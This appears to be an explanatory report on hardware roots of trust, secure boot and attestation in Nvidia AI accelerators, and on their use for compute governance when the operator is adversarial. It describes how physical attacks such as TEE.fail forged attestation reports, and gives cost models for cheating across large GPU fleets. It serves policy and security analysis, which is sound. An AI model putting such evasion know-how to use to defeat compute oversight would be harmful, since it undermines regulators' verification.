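# Hardware roots of trust and secure boot in AI accelerators as a foundation for governance

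## What a hardware root of trust does

A hardware root of trust is the part of a chip that every later security check on the chip depends on and that nothing else on the chip checks. It consists of a small amount of fixed code, secret values in permanent memory and the circuits that do the cryptography. The graphics processors (GPUs) and other AI accelerators that train and run large AI models in data centers have one for much the same reason that phones and laptops do: they need a way to start up running the software their maker intended.

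NIST, the US standards institute, describes firmware as software stored in a device's own nonvolatile memory, where it survives a loss of power. Firmware is an attractive target because, as OpenPRoT's platform firmware specification *Firmware Resiliency* points out, it runs beneath the operating system, so an attacker who alters it can persist on the machine and escape the usual security tools.

Any program that checks firmware before it runs must itself be checked, so engineers end the chain with code that nobody can change. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, name immutability and formal verification (a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification) as the foundation of a root of trust. Immutability alone does not make the root safe, because no later check on the chip will catch a mistake in the fixed code. People still choose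 to trust the root, and Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document from the body that writes internet protocols, distinguish that kind of choice from trustworthiness, which is a quality a system may or may not have.

Several parties have a stake in these checks. The maker designs the chip and signs its firmware. The operator owns or runs the chip and has physical possession of it. A tenant runs work on the operator's chips and may not trust the operator. Makers built the features below for operators and tenants. A newer and harder question is whether the same features can support a regulator-facing guarantee, which is a claim about a chip that an outside authority can rely on even if the operator wants it to be false.

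### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-384, which Nvidia's GPUs use at start-up, produces 384 bits (48 bytes). Changing a single bit of the input changes the output unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-384 hash. A device that stores a file's 48-byte hash can therefore check whether a copy is exact without keeping the file itself.

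A digital signature ties a file to whoever approved it. The signer keeps a private key $sk$ and publishes a matching public key $pk$. The signer computes $s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, H(m))$ from the hash $H(m)$ of a file $m$, and anyone can check the signature by running $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, H(m), s)$. Without $sk$, nobody can feasibly produce an $s$ that passes. A valid signature is therefore evidence of who approved the file, but not that the file is free of bugs.

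The check is useless if an attacker can choose the public key, and firmware files often include their own public key. The chip therefore needs its own record of which keys to accept. The CHIPS Alliance (2025), an industry group, describes one solution in its specification for Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design whose contributors include AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia. The factory writes hashes of the authorized keys into eFuses, which are on-chip bits that cannot be changed back once programmed. At start-up, the chip hashes the public key in the firmware file and uses the key only if its hash matches one stored in the fuses.

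A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device or organization, which lets someone with no prior connection to the device check its signatures. The key that signed the certificate may need a certificate too, which produces a chain ending at a root certificate that the person checking already holds. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) traces five certificates on Nvidia's H100 GPU, from the key that signs the chip's reports up to Nvidia's own root. The checking software discards the root certificate it receives and uses a local copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a complete and internally consistent forgery.

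### From power-on to ready

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the generations that include the H100 and its successors, start up.

When the GPU powers on, a small security processor inside it starts without waiting for the server's main processor. It runs its boot ROM, which is code fixed in the silicon during manufacture. The boot ROM checks the signature on a piece of the security processor's firmware, then starts that firmware. Meanwhile, the driver, the program the server's operating system uses to control the GPU, polls a register until the security processor is ready.

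The driver then sends a single message containing the address, in the server's memory, of the first mutable code, along with a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key of about 3,000 bits and a signature. First mutable code is the first replaceable firmware that a boot ROM checks and starts. On these GPUs, the boot ROM does this through the security processor's firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, the security processor copies the code before it verifies the signature. If it verified the signature first, the server could swap in a different file before the copy was made.

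If the signature is valid, the first mutable code runs. It reserves memory on the GPU, copies in the main firmware, checks it too, and starts it. The main firmware initializes the GPU and manages its resources, and the driver can then send work to the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, hardware blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

The first mutable code and the main firmware typically come bundled with the driver, so they reach the GPU from a computer the operator controls. The operator can keep the GPU from starting by withholding or damaging these files, but cannot make it run firmware that Nvidia never signed, as long as the checks are sound.

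Secure boot depends on the order of its stages. Birkholz and colleagues describe a simpler machine, in which read-only code starts a bootloader and the bootloader picks one of several operating system kernels. Only an intact bootloader will pick properly, so the read-only code has to check that the bootloader is intact before it chooses. A flaw at any stage undermines the later stages but not the earlier ones, so a flaw in the boot ROM, which runs first, undermines them all.

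### Refusing, recording and reporting

The sequence above is secure boot, in which each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid. Many chips also do measured boot, in which each stage computes a hash of the next, stores it as a record, and starts the next stage whatever the hash is.

The record is only useful if the firmware cannot rewrite its own entry. Each stage therefore has to take the measurement before the next stage runs, and the hash has to go somewhere tamper-proof. A common solution is a register that software can add to but never overwrite. Adding a measurement $m$ replaces the old value by

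$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two strings end to end. Malicious firmware can add further entries, but to hide its own it would have to find an input that brings the register back to an innocent value, and the hash function makes that infeasible.

In what its specification calls passive mode, Caliptra checks the signature on its own firmware but only measures the rest of the chip's firmware. The chip's start-up code gives Caliptra a hash of each piece of firmware before running it. Caliptra's boot ROM has room for at most eight hashes before Caliptra's own firmware loads. A chip that exceeds the limit has to disable attestation until the next full restart, evidently because Caliptra's designers preferred no report to an incomplete one. In a newer mode, Caliptra also authorizes the other firmware before it runs.

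Attestation lets an outsider check the device's recorded measurements. The verifier, the party or program doing the checking, sends the device a fresh random number. The device signs that number together with its measurements, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old good report. The verifier then checks the signature and the certificate chain, and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the maker publishes as correct. An H100 report contains 64 measurement records. Two standards, DICE for deriving the keys and SPDM for carrying the messages, cover most of the details.

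An example shows how secure boot, measured boot and attestation differ. Suppose a maker ships firmware version 7, discovers a security flaw, and ships version 8, but one operator leaves a chip on version 7. The maker's signature on version 7 is still valid, so the chip passes secure boot (assuming nothing in it blocks old versions). Measured boot correctly records the hash of version 7. The chip then fails attestation if the verifier's reference values include only version 8. Suppose instead that an operator edits the firmware on a chip that measures it without checking signatures. Secure boot would have prevented the edited firmware from running, but this chip starts normally and records the hash of the edited file, so the change can be noticed only at attestation.

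A pass means that the hashes match a published list, so it is only as reliable as that list. Birkholz and colleagues accordingly write of devices in a good state "for some value of 'good'". They also distinguish the verifier, who appraises the evidence, from the relying party, who decides what to do about it. The decision is easy for a tenant, who can withhold its data if the report shows a failure. Nvidia's optional confidential computing mode, which isolates a tenant's code and data from the operator, lets programs run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. A regulator can learn something from a failed report but has no data to withhold, and the report by itself does not stop the operator from using the chip.

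### On the chip or on the board

Some accelerator boards have another root of trust outside the GPU. An Nvidia engineer described how it works on H100 boards in a reply to the developer forum question *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* On boards with this additional root of trust, a separate controller chip controls the flash memory that stores the board's firmware. The chip starts first, then checks and loads the firmware for the GPU's security processor. The GPU's boot ROM checks that firmware again. The chip also controls updates to the flash and can report on the flash contents over a management channel that bypasses the server's operating system.

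A board-level root of trust mostly covers bytes in storage. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*, for example, describes the switch tray in Nvidia's GB200 systems, the unit that connects the GPUs in a rack. The tray has board-level roots of trust for the management controller, a programmable logic chip, the main processor's start-up firmware and each of two switch chips. Each root of trust measures its own firmware and both flash memories that hold its component's firmware. Another security chip measures the operating system's bootloaders and some of the start-up settings. Checking one tray therefore means collecting and comparing half a dozen reports.

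A board-level root of trust cannot check code that never passes through the flash. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, that includes the first mutable code and the main firmware, which are loaded from the server's memory, so evidence about them has to come from inside the GPU. An on-chip root of trust can cover this code and the chip's internal settings. Caliptra, for instance, includes in its measurements whether the chip's debug access is open. But an on-chip root cannot directly check the rest of the board, where somebody may have tampered with the management controller even if the GPU's firmware is intact. Some products therefore have both kinds. Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists the internal and external roots of trust of BlueField, a network processor, as separate things to check.

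The location matters even more when the attacker can open the case. A board-level root of trust reads the flash over exposed wiring, and the CHIPS Alliance warns in its specification that a reasonably skilled person with physical access can bypass its detection by inserting hardware on that wiring. A root of trust inside the chip is much harder to bypass. In the same specification, the CHIPS Alliance expects a physical attacker to trivially defeat firmware update and recovery, wherever those functions sit. An operator who wants to cheat has this kind of access, so board-level evidence deserves less weight than on-chip evidence in any guarantee meant to bind the operator.

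### The problems these features were built to solve

The first concern was tampered firmware. Under NIST's 2018 guidelines, platforms should protect their firmware from unauthorized changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover from them. Nertney and Mandakolathur stress that somebody could modify the hardware on its long route from factory to data center, before the customer ever switches it on. Caliptra goes further to protect the owner by requiring both the maker and the owner to sign its firmware, so that owners can ensure that only updates they have authorized reach their devices.

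A hardware root of trust also helps detect counterfeit parts. A fake card can copy a logo and a serial number, but it cannot sign with a key that exists only inside a genuine chip. One of the first uses Nvidia's customer documentation lists for attestation is proving that the hardware is genuine.

Untrusted cloud hosts are the case closest to the regulator's, because the operator is the potential attacker. A hospital that rents GPUs may not want the cloud company's administrators to read patient data. Confidential computing mode addresses this, and also defends against simple physical attacks, such as using a device to record traffic between the GPU and the server. Nvidia does not claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip package to probe its internal connections, which is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. This exclusion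 is reasonable for a tenant choosing among established cloud companies, but much less so when the operator owns thousands of chips and can sacrifice a few.

Commercial security sometimes treats a device's owner as a potential attacker. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships devices containing a valuable machine-learning model and wants to hide the model from attackers, possibly including the customer who bought the device. The manufacturer releases the key to the model only after the device passes attestation.

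Regulators became interested because the keys and checks were already in the chips. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* that much of what on-chip governance would need was already widely deployed, including on leading AI chips, and that export control enforcement was a promising first use. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, makes the same argument about verifying chips' locations, which Congress is considering requiring in the Chip Security Act. Nvidia itself will require specialized AI cloud firms outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Georgetown University researchers expect location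 checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but think the checks' shortcomings have had too little attention. *Secure, Governable Chips* also warned that commercial versions of these features are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and estimated that hardening them would take 18 months to four years.

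## Deciding whom the chip must resist when the owner is the adversary

A threat model is a written statement of what a system has to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and which attacks the designers have chosen not to defend against. In the Caliptra specification, the CHIPS Alliance describes attackers by their tools, access to the chip, and expertise. A layperson with a remote login poses a very different threat from an expert who has the chip on a bench and owns a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and rewire circuits.

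It makes sense to start a guarantee for regulators with a claim precise enough to be false, such as "All 10,000 GPUs at this site are genuine and have run only approved firmware since January", rather than "These chips are secure". The next step is to work out who would gain from making the claim false, what they can access, how much they could spend and whether they would mind getting caught. Someone must also decide how much cheating counts as failure. One altered GPU in 10,000 hardly matters for a rule about large training runs, unless its keys let the operator forge reports for the others.

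### Who holds what

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, credits confidential computing with separating who runs the chip (the operator) from who secures it (the maker) and who controls the data (the tenant). A guarantee made to a regulator also involves the regulator and, in the hardest cases, a rival state.

| Party | Holds | Wants | Can touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Chip designs, firmware-signing keys, reference values | To sell chips and keep customers' trust | Every chip before sale; afterwards, mostly through updates that the operator installs |
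| Operator | The chips, the servers, the building, spare parts | To use the chips freely, perhaps in breach of a rule | Everything outside the chip package, and the inside of any chip it is willing to ruin |
| Tenant | Its own data, code and models | To keep them from the operator | The virtual machine it rents |
| Regulator | Legal powers, perhaps a register of chips | Claims that stay true when the operator wants them false | Reports that arrive over a network; hardware only during an inspection |
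| Rival state | Laboratories, intelligence services, perhaps people inside a supplier | Computing power that nobody else can see or limit | Chips it owns or seizes, and possibly the supply chain |

These roles can overlap. Some cloud companies design their own chips, so they are both maker and operator. An AI company that trains models in its own data center is both operator and tenant. Confidential computing relies on a conflict of interest between those two roles, but such a company has no outside customer who could withhold data after a failed report. Even a separate tenant might collude with the operator if both want to avoid the same rule.

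The regulator also depends on the maker to provide signatures and reference values honestly, and the maker has interests of its own. NVIDIA argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. That position may be compatible with a rule that requires only reports of identity and firmware, but it would conflict with one that requires the maker to disable chips remotely.

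### Testing the argument against published threat models

Chip security has mostly protected users from other people. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that checking compliance with a rule implies a different threat model, in which "the users themselves could be attackers". The argument for distrusting existing chips goes roughly like this:

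1. Existing designs assume an owner who wants the protection to work.
2. A regulated operator may want it to fail.
3. That operator has physical possession of the chips, unlimited time, spare chips to experiment on and no duty to report a break.
4. **So** protections that rely on the operator's cooperation will fail.

The claim about existing designs is about half right. The threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing treats the server's owner as a possible attacker. According to Gu and colleagues, it assumes the attacker can control the server's start-up firmware, its operating system and its hypervisor, the program that runs customers' virtual machines. The attacker can also install firmware on the GPU, move it from one virtual machine to another or pull it out of the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur also count simple physical attacks as in scope, such as capturing data with an interposer,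 a device inserted into the PCIe or memory connections.

Nvidia's threat model also assumes a friendly owner in what it excludes, which is sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Excluding denial of service matters little to a tenant, who loses time but no secrets when a GPU goes offline. It matters more to a regulator because it covers the easiest way to cheat. An operator can block the attestation reports, or never turn on the optional confidential computing mode, and keep using the GPU. The regulator therefore needs either a rule that treats missing reports as a violation or a chip that stops working without fresh permission. Nvidia did not design confidential computing to provide either.

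Caliptra's threat model assumes a physical attacker has unrestricted access to the chip's connectors and ports. It covers attacks that leave the package intact, but the CHIPS Alliance only recommends countermeasures and leaves physical design to each chipmaker. The model excludes attacks that open the package, although the specification's table of assets includes invasive analysis of the fuses that hold the seed of the unique device secret, and proposes shielding them. A chipmaker could therefore follow the specification closely and still have no defense against an operator who opens chips.

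The CHIPS Alliance concedes that physical attackers can defeat updates and recovery. This matters little to a customer who wants the updates, but a regulator who needs an update to close a security hole has to rely on the operator to install it.

Some of Caliptra's protections need the owner's help by design. In case somebody stole a chip's device secret before delivery, the CHIPS Alliance suggests that the new owner program fresh random values into the fuses, register the resulting key and stop relying on the old identity to authenticate any other. This is sensible advice for a cloud company worried about its suppliers, but it doesn't help a regulator if the owner is the one who stole the secret.

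*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes RAND researchers who similarly conclude that the H100's security features exist for customers who share cloud hardware and do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

Regulated operators differ greatly in how much they want the protection to fail. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale from *Secure, Governable Chips*. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In covertly adversarial settings, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In openly adversarial settings, they spend very heavily and don't care about being discovered. A big cloud company with a reputation to lose is probably near the bottom of the scale for most rules, while a state that has decided to abandon a treaty is at the top. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025),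 a proposal for chips that need a license to run, assumes its main attacker is a covert non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion and treats a nation state working openly as a more ambitious case.

An operator can study the same chip for years, whereas a dishonest technician might get only an hour alone with a server. The operator's time is still limited, because AI chips lose value as newer ones arrive, and an attack that takes four years to develop may not be worth having. Spare chips are a bigger advantage than time. An operator with 10,000 GPUs can ruin 50 while learning how to open the package and lose only half a percent of the fleet.

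A lack of publicly reported flaws is weaker evidence of a chip's security for a regulator than for an ordinary customer. Academic researchers usually tell the vendor when they find a flaw. Operators have no duty to report one, and an operator who wanted to exploit a flaw would keep quiet even if the law required disclosure.

When the operator is the adversary, the existing protections that fail are those that need the operator to do something, such as install an update, switch on a mode or keep intruders away from the servers. A signature check in the boot ROM needs no help from the operator, and whether it holds depends on how well the maker built it.

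### TEE.fail

Research made public in October 2025 undermined the idea that physical attacks are expensive, on which much of the case for excluding them from threat models rests. In *TEE.fail*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, Chuang, Seto and colleagues defeated the confidential computing features of Intel and AMD server processors by observing traffic between the processor and its memory. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which an operator already has.

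The researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000, and companies that rely on these features had often argued that such attacks required expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory. The new figure excludes the researchers' labor, but someone repeating the attack would not have to redo most of that work.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came out shortly before, but SecurityWeek reported that they worked only against the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works against DDR5, so buying newer servers no longer avoids the problem.

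On the Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues took a fully updated, fully trusted processor and extracted a key that underpins attestation. With that key they could sign any report they liked. The attack also affected GPUs, because Nvidia's confidential computing depends on a protected virtual machine running on the server's processor. The researchers passed off another computer's GPU attestation as their own, and ran GPU workloads without protection while still passing Nvidia's checks.

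TEE.fail does not describe extracting any key from a GPU, so a report that a GPU is genuine and runs particular firmware could still be true. But a verifier could no longer tell whether that GPU was in the machine in question, or whether the work was running under protection. The attack therefore matters less to a regulator who wants only an inventory of genuine chips than to one who wants to know what the chips are doing.

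Intel replied that the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. It also told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update, the usual way to patch a processor after sale. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that Nvidia learned of the findings in June 2025 and acknowledged them.

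Nvidia's position is awkward because Nertney and Mandakolathur count memory interposers among the basic physical attacks that confidential computing should resist, but the maker of the processor whose memory is exposed disclaims that attack. A guarantee that depends on both Nvidia's chip and that processor covers only the attacks in the narrower threat model.

A vendor may still fix a flaw that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that required physical access and fell outside the threat model, but AMD still released fixes for several generations of server processors, some of them on December 2, 2025. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can replace. Because such fixes are voluntary, a regulator cannot base a guarantee on them.

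Schneier rejects the vendors' reply and argues that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. Chuang and colleagues attribute the conflict to a gap between design and use. Vendors built the server versions for data centers where the operator handles physical security, but customers adopted them to avoid trusting the operator. The vendors are right on the wording of their own documents, and a regulator can learn from those documents which failures the vendors feel no obligation to repair.

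The closest existing parallel to the regulator's problem may be a blockchain network that anyone can join, from anywhere, by presenting a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues broke the protections of several blockchain systems, including BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum ecosystem, and a privacy network called Secret. Since the disclosure, such projects have begun checking that the hardware sits in a trusted cloud facility, and some are drawing up lists of individual processors in places known to be secure. They are therefore trusting whoever guards the building again. A regulator could do the same by posting inspectors or requiring a trusted host, but the guarantee would then no longer depend on the chip alone.

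### What existing protections still offer

Confidential computing already treats the operator as hostile when it comes to software attacks, and many operators would never go further. Ansari divides attackers into three tiers, and expects commercial companies trying to avoid licensing or reporting costs to mostly exploit weak firmware checks and license-checking mistakes, and disguise their workloads. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle counter much of this. Well-resourced non-state groups might add selective physical attacks, and nation states have laboratories that can edit individual circuits. Ansari thinks remote attestation with commercial hardware is achievable in the near term, but that a version strong enough for governance still needs research.

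Signed firmware is an even better example of a protection that works against an unwilling owner. A GPU that requires signed firmware rejects unsigned firmware from everyone, including its owner, and Nvidia's signed firmware has a long record of resisting owners who wanted to change it. O'Gara and colleagues class secure boot as an extreme way of throttling a chip. But the signature only limits the operator to firmware that the maker approved. If none of that firmware enforces the regulator's rule, an operator can break the rule without tampering with anything.

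A regulator may also be able to accept imperfect protection. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it, and tamper-resistant if some of them can't afford to. A tamper-evident measure lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but doesn't stop it. By these definitions, whether a chip is tamper-proof depends on who the attacker is. Ansari argues that governance hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and should leave evidence when a state attacks its own chips. The model is nuclear inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks for signs of tampering rather than assuming it is impossible.

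### The cost of breaking one chip and 10,000

Whether cheating pays depends on how the cost divides between work the attacker does once and work the attacker repeats for every chip. Let $F$ be the one-off cost, $c$ the cost per chip, $g$ the gain per chip and $n$ the number of chips. Ignoring the risk of getting caught, cheating pays when

$$g > \frac{F}{n} + c.$$

Suppose that evading a rule is worth $20,000 per chip. The figures below are assumptions for three hypothetical attacks, not estimates for any real GPU, although the $1,000 is the upper limit on equipment cost from TEE.fail.

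| Attack | One-off cost | Cost per chip | Total for 1 chip | Total for 10,000 chips | Average per chip at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work on every chip | $2 million | $50,000 | $2.05 million | $502 million | $50,200 |
| Cheap device for every chip | $500,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 | $10.5 million | $1,050 |
| Firmware flaw that works on every chip | $10 million | $10 | about $10 million | $10.1 million | $1,010 |

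None of these attacks is worth it for a single chip. An operator with 10,000 chips stands to gain $200 million. The laboratory attack loses money at any scale because each chip costs more to break than it returns. The cheap device pays for itself from the 27th chip, and the firmware flaw from about the 500th. Making the firmware flaw twice as hard to find would add only $1,000 per chip for this operator, so a regulator facing large fleets should care much more about the per-chip cost $c$ than about the fixed cost $F$.

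Ansari similarly argues that laboratory attacks do not scale, and considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That may be too confident. A covert project with $1 billion could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, twice the assumed cost of the laboratory attack, if it had non-financial reasons to want the result. Attack tools such as electron microscopes and focused ion beams are also getting cheaper, as O'Gara and colleagues note, while a chip in a data center keeps the protections it came with. Ansari worries more about a state that compromises the supply chain, because a backdoor added in the design or at the factory would affect an entire production run for a one-time cost.

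The comparison assumes that breaking one chip gains the attacker only that chip. TEE.fail suggests this may not hold, since a key from one machine let the researchers sign reports for any other. If a verifier accepts GPU reports forged in a similar way, faking the entire fleet would cost little more than breaking one chip.

Detection adds another cost. If $p$ is the probability of getting caught and $L$ is the resulting loss, cheating pays only when $ng > F + nc + pL$. With the cheap device and 10,000 chips, the operator stands to gain $189.5 million, so a 50% chance of detection would deter it only if the loss were above $379 million. Inspectors do not need to open every server to reach a high probability. If the operator has altered a fraction $q$ of the chips, and an inspector can always recognize an altered chip, then checking $k$ chips at random finds at least one with a probability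 of about

$$p = 1-(1-q)^k.$$

Checking 30 chips at random gives a 96% chance of finding an altered one if one chip in ten is altered, but only a 3% chance if ten in 10,000 are. Random inspection is therefore good at catching large-scale cheating but unlikely to find a handful of chips whose keys somebody has stolen. It also has little effect on an openly adversarial state, which doesn't mind being discovered, though it may give other countries some warning.

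The remaining option against such an attacker is to raise the cost of attacking each chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can check claims about their use and, optionally, enforce rules. The power to set those rules could rest with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. These enclosures would have to let out a lot of heat, and they could stop operators from repairing their own hardware. O'Gara and colleagues also warn about false alarms. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a site with 10,000 of them would have nearly three a day. If the enclosures responded by wiping the keys their GPUs need to start, each false alarm would put a working GPU out of service.

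## Taking stock of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

Nvidia advertises a long list of security features for its data-center GPUs. Some of them work only in a mode that the operator may never have turned on, so the list alone is not much use to a regulator. For each feature, an assessor has to ask whether the GPU has it, whether it is always on, whether people outside Nvidia can find out how it works, and who controls it.

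### From Volta to Rubin

According to NVIDIA, its Volta-generation V100 GPU used the AES cipher to authenticate firmware. AES is symmetric, so the same secret key both creates and checks an authentication code. Anyone who extracted the key from one chip could create codes that pass on every chip with the same key. Hopper GPUs instead check RSA signatures at start-up with a public key, which can't be used to forge signatures.

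The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, which is harder for outsiders to study, and firmware revocation, which lets Nvidia withdraw a version it no longer trusts. They also added countermeasures against fault injection, where an attacker disturbs a chip's power or clock to make it skip a check. Hopper added measured boot and what Nvidia calls an on-die root of trust. Ampere GPUs already had a boot ROM, so the new part of the root of trust seems to have been a separate, dedicated processor.

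Hopper was also the first generation with confidential computing mode, which developed from a video copy-protection feature. Earlier GPUs could hold decoded video in a protected region of memory, and only the display hardware could copy it out. Nvidia's engineers reused this approach for a partial version on Ampere, then built the full version for Hopper. Film studios wanted protection from the GPU's owner, so this part of the design was originally meant to resist a hostile owner.

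Blackwell mostly changed the links between chips. When several Hopper GPUs work together in a confidential setup, they send unencrypted traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast GPU-to-GPU connection, whereas Blackwell can encrypt it. Blackwell also has hardware for a more direct connection to the tenant's protected virtual machine. On Hopper, the sender encrypts data and leaves it in a shared area of server memory, called a bounce buffer, and the receiver copies it out and decrypts it. Blackwell can in principle skip this step with two standards. TDISP lets a virtual machine give a device access to its protected memory, and IDE encrypts the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU.

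The software has lagged behind the hardware. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for Nvidia's driver version 590 still list only bounce buffers for both generations. The Blackwell GPUs tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also used them. An assessor therefore needs to check the installed driver and the server's processor as well as the model of GPU.

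The next generation, Rubin, was in full production by March 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026). Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* describes a single protected environment that covers a whole rack, including the processors, the GPUs and the links between them. The processor may be the biggest change, because confidential computing mode needs a server processor that can run a protected virtual machine. Aubrey's comparison table marks the feature as supported on Rubin's Vera processor but not available on its predecessor, Grace. Nvidia pairs Grace with Blackwell GPUs in racks that, Aubrey writes, underpin many of today's largest AI deployments. If the table is right, many of the GPUs a regulator would care about most are paired with a processor that cannot support the mode.

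However, a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* implies that the large Grace racks support confidential computing, because it attributes the feature's absence on the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, to that product's chip alone. The reply is probably wrong, since NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which lists hardware for running confidential workloads in containers, includes the B200 GPU but no Grace rack.

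Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, identify binding separate components into one trusted system as an open problem in rack-scale attestation. Without that binding, an operator could answer an attestation request with a report from a different component, much as the TEE.fail researchers used another computer's GPU attestation. Less information is available about how Rubin starts up. A July 2026 Nvidia article on the Rubin GPU's architecture is almost entirely about performance and mentions neither the boot ROM nor the root of trust, so an assessor should not assume that the boot sequence below applies to Rubin.

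### The boot processors and the board around them

Gu and colleagues identify three small processors inside the H100 that do much of the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the code that follows. The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs the main firmware. The third, SEC2, works mainly in confidential computing mode, where it decrypts data, checks signed commands and wipes memory.

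On Hopper and Blackwell, a single message from the driver starts the chain from the FSP through the first mutable code to the GSP's main firmware. On Ampere, according to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver had to extract several programs from the GPU's start-up firmware and manage both SEC2 and the GSP. SEC2's boot ROM checked a program called the Booter, which loaded the main firmware onto the GSP. Other programs initialized the device and set up a region of its memory. Each privileged program is another possible source of bugs, and on Ampere the operator's computer coordinated them all. On Hopper, the FSP finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads. The shorter chain is easier to assess, although it depends more on the FSP.

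SEC2's place in the newer chain is uncertain. The Nvidia engineer who answered *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* put it last, after the GSP. Gu and colleagues, who studied the driver's source code, think SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell. The Linux documentation describes start-up on both generations without giving SEC2 a role. These accounts may describe different products. If so, an assessor would have to ask Nvidia which boot sequence a particular model uses.

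On some boards, a Microchip controller called the CEC1736 is the board-level root of trust. The forum engineer considered it more fundamental than the FSP because it starts first, but also described it as optional. A board without it lacks a second check on the FSP's firmware and a separate way to report what is in the flash. Such a board still rejects unsigned firmware because the FSP's boot ROM checks it.

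Some settings are also stored outside the GPU's silicon. Nvidia calls these settings knobs, and they include error correction, NVLink configuration, sharing a GPU between virtual machines, and confidential computing mode. Each knob has an active value for the current session and a persistent value that applies from the next start-up. Gu and colleagues write that the confidential computing setting can be kept in an EEPROM, a rewritable memory chip attached to the GPU. Unlike an eFuse, an EEPROM can be changed back to its old value. Two GPUs with identical signed firmware can therefore behave very differently, and a regulator who knows only the firmware version can't tell whether confidential computing is on.

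### What is always on, and who can switch the rest

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use secure boot whether or not confidential computing mode is on. The Linux documentation describes the signature checks as part of how every one of these GPUs starts, and the identity key is in the fuses whatever mode the operator chooses.

The signature checks protect the GPU's firmware but not the workloads that run on it. Gu and colleagues point out that when confidential computing is off, server administrators can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. An operator can therefore watch or alter whatever runs on a GPU that has passed every check at start-up.

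The H100 has three confidential computing settings. CC-Off is the standard one and has none of the protections. CC-On turns on a firewall around the GPU's registers and most of its memory, and encrypts data moving between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. It also closes a hardware debug port, switches off the performance counters and limits the server's management controller to basic health information. It does not encrypt the memory inside the GPU package, which Nvidia considers safe from everyday physical attack tools. CC-DevTools turns the counters back on so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. Hopper servers also have a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs to one virtual machine. Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted in this mode for speed.

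The operator controls the GPU's confidential computing mode, and the tenant cannot turn it on. The operator changes the setting with a command from the server over PCIe or from the server's management controller, and the change takes effect after a reset. The GPU wipes its memory during this process, so the operator cannot turn the protection off halfway through a job and read the tenant's data.

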